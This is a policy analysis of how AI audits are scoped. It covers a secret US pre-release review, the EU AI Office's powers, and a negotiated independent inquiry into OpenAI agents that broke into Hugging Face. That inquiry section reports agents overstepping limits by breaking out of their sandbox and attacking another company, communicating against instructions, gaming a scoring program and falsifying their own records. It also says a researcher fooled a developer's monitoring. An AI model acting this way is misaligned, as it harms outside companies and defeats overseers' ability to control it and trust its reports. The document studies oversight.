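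The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the review. The order gives CAISI no named role, although it requires officials to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, which houses CAISI. This arrangement gives the review access to the government's best knowledge of cyberattacks, but it gives a smaller role to CAISI, the agency with a published mandate to test for biological and chemical risks.

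### What is known about the models and tests

Officials finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state of the art". Closed models run on their developers' own systems. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. The framework refers to national security risks in general, so the reviewers may look beyond the cyber capabilities named in the order, but nobody outside the process can confirm that they do.

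Exempting open models is hard to reconcile with the purpose of pre-release testing. A developer can withdraw a closed model if officials find a problem after release, but nobody can reliably recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so the last good chance to test it is before release. Kyle, by contrast, told the British institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

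The exemption is easier to defend if open models trail the best closed ones. Officials would then see each new capability first in a closed model, and software companies would have some months to fix their products before an open model had the same capability. Many developers of open models are also foreign and might not volunteer for testing. The administration seems undecided, since officials told companies they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

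The *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in court by Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the framework's release, cites reports that a covered model would stay in a high-security environment that logs access during the 30-day review, and that the developer's employees would have only restricted access to it. If these reports are accurate, the review could interrupt internal use and make it harder for the developer to change the model during the test. But it wouldn't cover the months before the review, and a developer that expects restricted access for 30 days has a reason to finish its own work with the model first.

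### How voluntary is it?

The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence for new models. But ten days after it appeared, the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. In the meantime, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing the model more widely.

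The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The Democratic-aligned think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to set conditions, including disclosure and court review.

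Such pressure might widen the framework's coverage, because a developer that fears an export order has good reason to submit its model. It might also make developers more careful about what they tell officials. Outsiders can't tell which has happened, because the government hasn't named the participating companies.

### The dispute over secrecy

Some of the secrecy is easy to justify, because if the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to pass them and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks worry the United States most. But the order classifies only the process for measuring cyber capabilities. It doesn't require officials to hide the length of the review, the risks it covers, or the rules for choosing trusted partners. An unnamed White House official told Axios that although some of the materials were unclassified, the government was not "going to broadcast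 them to everyone".

Secrecy may hurt companies outside the briefings first. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will see the details. A smaller developer may have to decide whether to join before it has read the terms. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* raised this problem before the first briefing. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public won't learn the criteria or the reasons for a result.

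Because the reviews are secret, outsiders also cannot tell what they leave out. The ICO, by contrast, announced that its audits excluded generative AI. If the American reviewers have decided not to test whether models can help with biological weapons, a hospital or a state legislator has no way to know that someone else should run those tests.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, and the published tests that outsiders rely on would become rarer still.

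Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September. Two weeks later, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides reached an agreement that month. By early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

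### The EU AI Office's powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

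| | UK institute | CAISI | US framework | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it compel access? | No | No | No, according to the order | Yes |
| When does it test? | Before or after release | Before or after release | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | No fixed time |
| Main risks | Cyber, chemical, biological, crime, loss of control | Cyber, biological, chemical | Cyber, perhaps others | Systemic risks |
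| Open models? | Yes | Yes | Exempt | Yes, if they pose systemic risk |

The Office doesn't have to test a model before release, and developers don't need its approval to release one. Developers must do their own evaluations of models with systemic risk, and can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that follow the code assess at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also send the Office a report on each model, normally before release, so the Office can usually read the developer's account by then and check it later. The British institute may test a model before release but can't require further access afterwards.

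Manipulation is an addition to the institutes' usual list, and it could bring chatbots that exploit lonely or credulous users into scope. The four dangers don't include ordinary bias in recruitment. Other parts of the AI Act cover it, but they apply to the recruitment tool rather than the underlying model.

The EU AI Act also has a gap for models used only inside the company that developed them. Most of its duties depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market. According to the Act's recitals, a model may not count as placed on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The AI Office may know that such a model exists, because developers must report models above the compute threshold, but it might struggle to justify testing a model that was never placed on the market.

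It is unclear whether the Office has used its new powers since August. It could request documents or begin an evaluation without announcing it, so a lack of announcements isn't good evidence of inactivity. Older models are also a lower priority for now, because developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

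## Negotiating scope with the company under investigation

What outsiders examine after an incident can also depend on the developer's consent. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. California, where OpenAI is based, didn't require the company to report the break-in or admit outside auditors. OpenAI still invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, and negotiated with them over what they could ask, see and publish.

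### The agreed terms

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, partly to fill gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI added a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

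The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and when, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the evidence dates from 7 to 13 July.

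The agreement barred the investigators from examining anything else, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI had disclosed that agents were communicating without permission in training from May, and that they went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, but the inquiry covered neither.

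OpenAI chose the start and end dates. The end date is well supported, because Hugging Face reports cutting off the agents' access on 13 July and the transcripts are consistent with that. The start date is when, according to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to a particular internal system. Checking whether this was the first time was out of scope.

Shortly before the agreement, METR published a list of what it thought a thorough investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, which went well beyond what OpenAI provided.

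| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| All the models involved, to run again in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

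METR had also said a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did. The investigators reached their agreement nine days after OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and published four weeks later.

The most important thing the investigators lacked was access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant the investigators could only study records of what the model had done. They had to infer from transcripts whether a particular instruction mattered, which they could have measured by running the model 100 times with that instruction changed.

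### What the outsiders added

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives its length as 37 pages and the outside report's as 91. OpenAI's report includes a hypothetical message between agents but no real ones, and it leaves out the instructions that researchers had given the agents. The outside report quotes the agents' messages and reasoning at length. It also describes the instructions, which allowed only one way of completing each task and warned that other ways would fail.

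METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had communicated although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had said in July that its models went to Hugging Face because they thought it might store the answers to their test. The investigators found instead that the agents could already produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. A company that believed OpenAI's explanation might only hide the answers better, which wouldn't have removed the agents' motive to study the scoring program.

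A third finding, which matters to anyone who audits agents from their records, is that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples were small experiments and easy to spot, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in rewriting its record afterwards. They couldn't rule it out, though, because successful tampering might leave no trace.

OpenAI's report covers some of what the agreement kept from the outsiders. Forlini writes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that the company didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. METR and Redwood did not see this report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers,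 including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. But OpenAI brought in those advisers, and the public has mainly the company's own account of why it took so long to notice the break-in.

The main criticism of the inquiry is that its scope was too narrow. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers had done a good job but that their report hardly touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures". He wanted to know what the company knew and when. An investigator who can examine only the agents' behaviour can't answer that, even with good transcripts.

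### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. Its comments led the investigators to make corrections and to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

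As a safeguard, METR stated on the first page that, apart from removals marked in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This statement is valuable because the investigators had seen the removed material and would have risked their reputations by misdescribing it. But it covers only their conclusions on seven questions and gives no assurance about records they never saw.

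The investigators also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, a pressure that no statement can remove. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating removals, but they stand by their substantive claims. Few auditors admit to such pressure, and the admission makes the rest of the report easier to trust. It also gives readers reason to be more confident in the report's counts and quotations than in its tone.

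### Why California required no report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident under SB 53 | How the Hugging Face break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
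| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm near the law's minimum, which, as in Illinois, is over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

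The fourth kind excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That wording is narrower than KQED's account, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to make agents hack software, not to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exception may not have applied.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The deception must be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, but these agents mostly tried to fool a scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Someone would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and that the models were trained with enough compute to count as frontier models.

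An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood published their evidence of falsified records 16 days later, but it probably wouldn't have changed the answer. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 wasn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for an ordinary theft of customers' passwords, which has little to do with frontier models. But the law's findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that concerned legislators, and this incident involved both. Most of the reporting duty depends on how much harm an incident did, so a developer can leave a near miss unreported.

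The public would have learned little from a mandatory report anyway. The state's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. The voluntary inquiry produced far more evidence than a mandatory report would have, but it happened only because OpenAI wanted it.

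Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required annual third-party audits, and OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026, after the break-in, the company asked California to add rules to SB 53. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation, and the seven agreed questions don't apply to it.

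### An experiment on access, data and compute

Companies rarely give auditors everything they ask for, so it helps to know what auditors can do without. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many of the model's answers it had, and how large the probe was, which represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, a probe saw only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence and then its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between question and answer.

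The probes were tested on three tasks: estimating a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people; detecting when a developer passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another; and detecting when a language model was lying. For the second and third tasks, the score is the chance that a probe ranks a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

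| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
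| Lies | 4 language models with 24–72 billion parameters | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

More queries can make up for a lack of access to the model's internals in the fairness audit, because the gap in selection rates between groups is a property of the model's answers. Suppose a model selects about half of each of two groups. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 10 percentage points with 50 answers per group and about one point with 5,000. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets can therefore refuse to open the model and still allow a good fairness audit, if it lets the auditor ask enough questions.

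Probes that saw only the model's yes or no did no better than chance at detecting substituted answers, whatever their size and however many answers they had, because a false "yes" looks exactly like a true one. Access to hidden layers helps because a developer then has to fake a whole series of calculations that fit the question. Even with full access, though, probes scored only about 0.69 on average, which means a probe would flag the wrong answer in roughly three of every ten pairs.

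Lie detection falls in between. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer, and for one of the four models, Mistral's, more data could make up for it completely. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, so a developer could often withhold the deeper layers with little effect on this kind of audit.

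The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one new kind of lie the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made scores on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned the peculiarities of the kind they were trained on. This is discouraging for incident investigations, where the deception is likely to be of a new kind.

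All of these audits were simulations. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five input numbers and learned from artificial data, and the lies used to train the probes came from models instructed to deceive. Some of the published charts show the best of 64 runs, but a real auditor has no answer key for picking the best run. A better method than these probes might also achieve more with the same resources. The exact exchange rates are therefore a poor basis for a contract or a law. The reasoning behind the first two results should still hold for larger models, since more answers reduce sampling error but can't reveal information that the answers don't contain.

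### What the investigators could make up for

In the OpenAI inquiry, computing power made up for much of the shortage of time. The 1,300 transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. Even if they had averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 50 hours for each and more than 30 working years for them all. The investigators instead had AI agents search the transcripts, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. At their request, the company also raised the limit on how fast they could use the model, eventually to ten times its original level.

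Using GPT-5.6 Sol made the investigators' work faster but less reliable. The model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case its account played down conduct that the investigators considered plainly malicious. They found no sign that it had lied to them but doubted that they would have noticed. They thought a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. A model from another developer might have reduced the conflict of interest.

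The investigators could also check whether the data was complete. They took 100 random messages that agents had sent and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The test takes little work, and any auditor who works from a company's selection of records could use a version of it.

More computing power could not have removed the other limits. Transcripts from July cannot show what agents did in May, or how the missing model would have behaved with different instructions. Answering the questions about OpenAI's safeguards and its response would have required different records and interviews with different people.

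### Voluntary access and independence

METR had accepted similar conditions earlier in the year. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to METR's own summary, reposted by backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free access and tokens.

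These terms produced evidence that outsiders could hardly have obtained otherwise. Government testers often see a model only shortly before its release, but METR examined models that the companies were still using internally. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR published this unflattering result, so the right of approval didn't suppress everything. The report also concluded, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small unauthorised operation.

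Readers can't tell what the companies declined to approve, and they learn less about individual companies than METR does. METR (2025) had planned the exercise to judge risk from the whole industry, and the detailed findings on each company went into the private reports. Developers that don't take part avoid even this scrutiny. In July, KQED pointed out that other developers' silence didn't show that their models had never escaped control.

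METR is funded by donations, so money threatens its independence less than its need for access does. A company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate with the next. A hypothetical example shows why an investigator might still accept narrow terms. Suppose ten companies each have a serious incident, and each incident raises seven questions about the agents and five about the company's own failures. An investigator who insists on asking all twelve gains access to two companies and asks 24 questions in total, while one who settles for the seven about the agents gains access to eight companies and asks 56.

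| | Strict investigator | Flexible investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents examined | 2 | 8 |
| Answers about the agents | 14 | 56 |
| Answers about the company's failures | 10 | 0 |

The flexible approach is far better for a researcher who wants to understand why agents misbehave, but a regulator can't use it to find out whether companies supervise their agents properly, even by repeating it after every incident. METR's choice therefore makes sense for METR, but somebody with legal powers has to ask the other five questions. California's attorney general could do so in this case. The ICO's enquiries about OpenAI's agents might also address some of them, though only where personal data is involved.

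Developers could improve the terms without giving up much secrecy. A company publishing a document that SB 53 requires may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood allowed it to remove anything non-public. Under SB 53's rule, OpenAI could still have protected its training details, and the attorney general would know that a complete copy existed.

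## Keeping audit scope up to date

The ICO left generative AI out of its recruitment audits and set no date for examining it. OpenAI never had to answer the questions that its agreement with METR and Redwood ruled out. Proposals for closing such gaps range from a published list, which would take officials a few days to write, to evaluators who work inside AI companies all year.

### Exclusion lists with a review date

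A regulator could publish a list of what its audits leave out, giving for each item the reason, the official responsible and a date by which that official must reconsider it. The list wouldn't by itself bring any technology into an audit, but it would stop a named exclusion from lasting only because nobody thinks about it again. An entry for the ICO's recruitment audits might have looked like this.

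| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Left out | Generative AI, including chatbots and tools that draft job adverts |
| Reason | Guidance on generative AI is unfinished |
| Who examines it in the meantime | Nobody, for recruitment tools |
| Official responsible | Head of audit |
| Review by | December 2024 |
| If nobody renews the exclusion | The next recruitment audit covers it |

The last field matters most. It would have required the ICO to plan an audit or publish a new reason for waiting once it had published its conclusions on generative AI in December 2024.

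The US Government Accountability Office has kept a comparable list, the High Risk List, since 1990. It names federal programmes vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement. The office updates it every two years and publishes the conditions for leaving it. Some programmes have improved enough to come off, but Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, has been on it from the start. A problem can evidently stay on such a list for decades without anyone solving it, which is a reason to make audit exclusions lapse unless an official renews them.

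Legislators, customers and other regulators learn the most from a published list of what audits leave out. Suppliers learn less from it than regulators may fear, because they usually know already whether an auditor has visited them. If an entry would help attackers, the regulator could publish a general description and give the details to a legislative committee in confidence.

### Reviews after an update, an incident or a test result

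A scheduled review may come months after a system has changed, so regulators could also reopen an audit's scope after a major model update, a serious incident or a test that reveals a new capability. This would mainly update which model version and time period the audit covers, but a striking test result could also lead regulators to include a whole technology they had excluded.

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of work by Brundage and colleagues, lists continuous monitoring as one of their eight principles for audits. Continuous monitoring is difficult because of the amount of work involved. If a developer updated each of its five products monthly, a three-week examination of each of the 60 updates would take 900 working days a year. Giving each update a one-day check and fully examining only four would take 120 days. Auditors could choose one of those four at random from the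 updates that passed the short check, to find out whether the check misses problems.

An event can also set off a review that achieves too little. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered new instructions for pilots in less than ten days. In December, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed in March 2019. The FAA had looked at the right danger but hadn't decided in advance how high an estimate would ground the aircraft. A rule for AI could, for example, bar a developer from giving a model to more users until the review is finished.

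Companies can fairly object that they would never know what an auditor might ask next. Regulators could answer much of this objection by publishing the events that reopen scope and by separating what auditors may examine from what they may count as a breach. An auditor who found an unexpected capability could report it immediately, but the company would be in breach only if it failed to address the capability after a new requirement took effect.

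### What annual revision did for bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve has revised the scope of its bank stress test every year for more than a decade. Each year it invents a severe economic crisis and estimates whether large banks have enough capital to survive it. The new scenario can include a danger that the previous one left out.

The Federal Reserve's severe stress-test scenarios for 2022 and 2023 both assumed a deep recession with short-term interest rates near zero. Instead, rates rose quickly from March 2022, and Silicon Valley Bank lost heavily on its bonds and failed a year later. The bank had grown quickly and wasn't due for its first supervisory stress test until 2024. An earlier test would probably have helped little, because the scenario didn't include rising rates. In 2024 the Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios in which interest rates rose and deposits became more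 expensive.

The tests may still have been worthwhile. The largest American banks entered the 2020 recession with plenty of capital, although government support makes it hard to tell how much the tests contributed. For AI audits, a schedule can likewise make officials rewrite the scope, but it doesn't ensure that they anticipate the right problem. An event-based review in mid-2022 could have caught what the annual scenario missed, because it was widely known that interest rates were rising.

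### Choosing some systems at random

Both methods depend on someone noticing a reason to look. A regulator can also reserve some audits for systems chosen at random, which corrects the tendency to visit only companies with a bad record.

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems and 5% of them have an undetected fault. If a regulator checks *n* systems at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty system is about 1 − 0.95^*n*, or 64% for 20 checks and 95% for 60. The exact figures are slightly higher, at 64.5% and 95.8%, because the regulator wouldn't check the same system twice.

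| Invented situation | 20 random checks | 60 random checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% have the fault, and a check always finds it | 64% | 95% |
| 5% have the fault, and a check finds it half the time | 40% | 78% |
| 1% have the fault, and a check always finds it | 18% | 45% |

The calculation assumes that the regulator has a complete list of systems, that every system on it is equally likely to be chosen, and that no company can refuse. Few regulators have a complete list. The top row also assumes that auditors will recognise the fault when they see it, which is unlikely if nobody knows about that kind of fault. If the audit criteria are New York City's impact ratios, checking 60 hiring tools at random still won't reveal that they reject disabled applicants.

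If all 60 checks find nothing, the regulator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the systems have a fault of the kind the checks can detect.

A regulator that suspects new systems of having most of the faults could divide its 20 checks, choosing ten from all systems and ten from the new ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 systems are new. If 40 of the 50 faulty systems are new, the regulator is over 99% likely to find a fault. If its suspicion is wrong and all the faults are in old systems, it still has about a 40% chance of finding one, whereas 20 checks of new systems alone would find nothing.

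These numbers are harder to reach in practice. The ICO completes a few dozen audits a year. If it chose the targets of four of them at random, it would have only a 19% chance of finding a fault that affects one system in 20. A small regulator would therefore do better to use quick checks for its random sample, as the privacy authorities did when they looked at hundreds of children's websites, and keep full audits for following up on what it finds.

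From the 1960s, the US Internal Revenue Service audited random samples of tax returns and used the results to update the risk-scoring formula that selected other returns for audit. Many people resented these random audits, which put honest taxpayers through a line-by-line examination. The audits were also easy to cancel, because the people who went through them couldn't see the benefit. The agency dropped a sample planned for 1994 returns and didn't resume until it sampled returns for 2001, with less intrusive audits. As a result, its formula relied for years on returns from 1988.

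An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives a reason to limit random selection. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some factories, assigning the extra inspections at random. The factories complied only slightly better. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because officials had a good idea which factories polluted most. A regulator of AI agents rarely knows its companies that well. Random selection is most useful where the regulator's records are thinnest, and should make up a smaller share of the programme as the records improve.

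### Stating an audit's limits on a card

Some exclusions will remain however an authority selects companies, and people who rely on an audit need to know about them. Staufer and colleagues (2025) propose "audit cards", which Goyal and colleagues describe as a way to standardise evaluations. A card would state who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports omitted important information, including conflicts of interest and the auditors' level of access.

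The card should also state the intended use of a result. According to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, evaluators should state the risks or opportunities they are testing for and the context of use. A test may simulate an ordinary user, an expert or someone with bad intentions. If a model refuses to write malicious code in a test that simulates an ordinary user, a hospital shouldn't conclude that it would also refuse a skilled criminal.

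A card takes little work to produce, since auditors already know almost everything on it. Security concerns need not prevent them from publishing one. UK AISI summarises the Canadian position as broad transparency combined with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold sensitive material such as data on weapons or new ways round a model's safeguards. The White House could apply the same principle to its secret reviews of frontier models by publishing the dangers covered, the version tested and the length of the review, without revealing any test questions.

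Cards do not make a narrow audit any broader. A company can publish a frank card for a weak audit, and customers may never read it. Cards would have more effect if buyers or regulators refused to accept an audit for purposes its card ruled out.

### Evaluators inside the company

Several legislators now want evaluators to have a desk, a login and permission to attend meetings at the company they audit. This would improve both access and timing. An outsider who visits for six days sees mainly the records that the company has found, while an embedded evaluator can follow a model from its first training run and notice when staff start using it in a new way.

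In Congress, the most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents it as a minimum that states may exceed and as a law "built to adapt as the technology changes". According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Companies could therefore no longer legally use a covered model internally for months without such testing. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a developer could by then reach today's capabilities with about a fifteenth of the compute.

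Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers. California's proposed Assure Act would put third-party auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). In Massachusetts, the Senate has passed a bill requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version lacks this requirement, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

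| Proposal | Who would check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft in Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations, with approval needed before release | Bill in Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Revised bill in Congress |
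| Assure Act | Third-party auditors inside major companies | Proposed in California |
| Massachusetts provision | Independent evaluators | Passed by the Senate only |
| White House accord | An external auditor hired by each company | Voluntary |

The White House accord will produce results soonest. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there is a standard to check against.

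### How much an inside evaluator should see

An auditor can be hired and still be restricted in what it may look at. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published a voluntary standard called AEF-1 in 2025. Bodkin and colleagues describe it as a checklist that evaluators can use to show they had a baseline level of independence, access and transparency. AEF-1 sets conditions for access to the AI system, data and documentation, but doesn't require access to the development process, the software code or the people who build the system. An evaluation could meet the standard and still miss that a team lets an unreleased model change the software used to test it.

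Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should withstand deception. According to Bodkin and colleagues, auditors would stay for months from the second level up. They would examine governance and security as well as models, and interview staff about how processes work in practice. Customers could then distinguish a brief test from a long examination, even if neither found a serious problem.

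Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors also check whether developers understand their own work, which even these levels omit. AI now writes at least three-quarters of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and staff can approve changes they haven't read. In a "comprehension audit", an auditor picks a piece of research or a change to a model and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they must pause its development and hold back any release that depends on it until they can. The auditor samples contributions instead of reviewing everything, so the process needn't slow every project.

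Nobody has published results from a comprehension audit at a frontier developer, and a change that good researchers understand may still prove dangerous. But the proposal shows why an auditor might need to be inside the company, since testing from outside can't establish whether a researcher read the code.

Developers have been more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that third-party assessments can build confidence in safety claims and add expertise, but says its members use them "where appropriate". That wording leaves the decision to each company, which may be least likely to choose an assessment when it expects a bad result.

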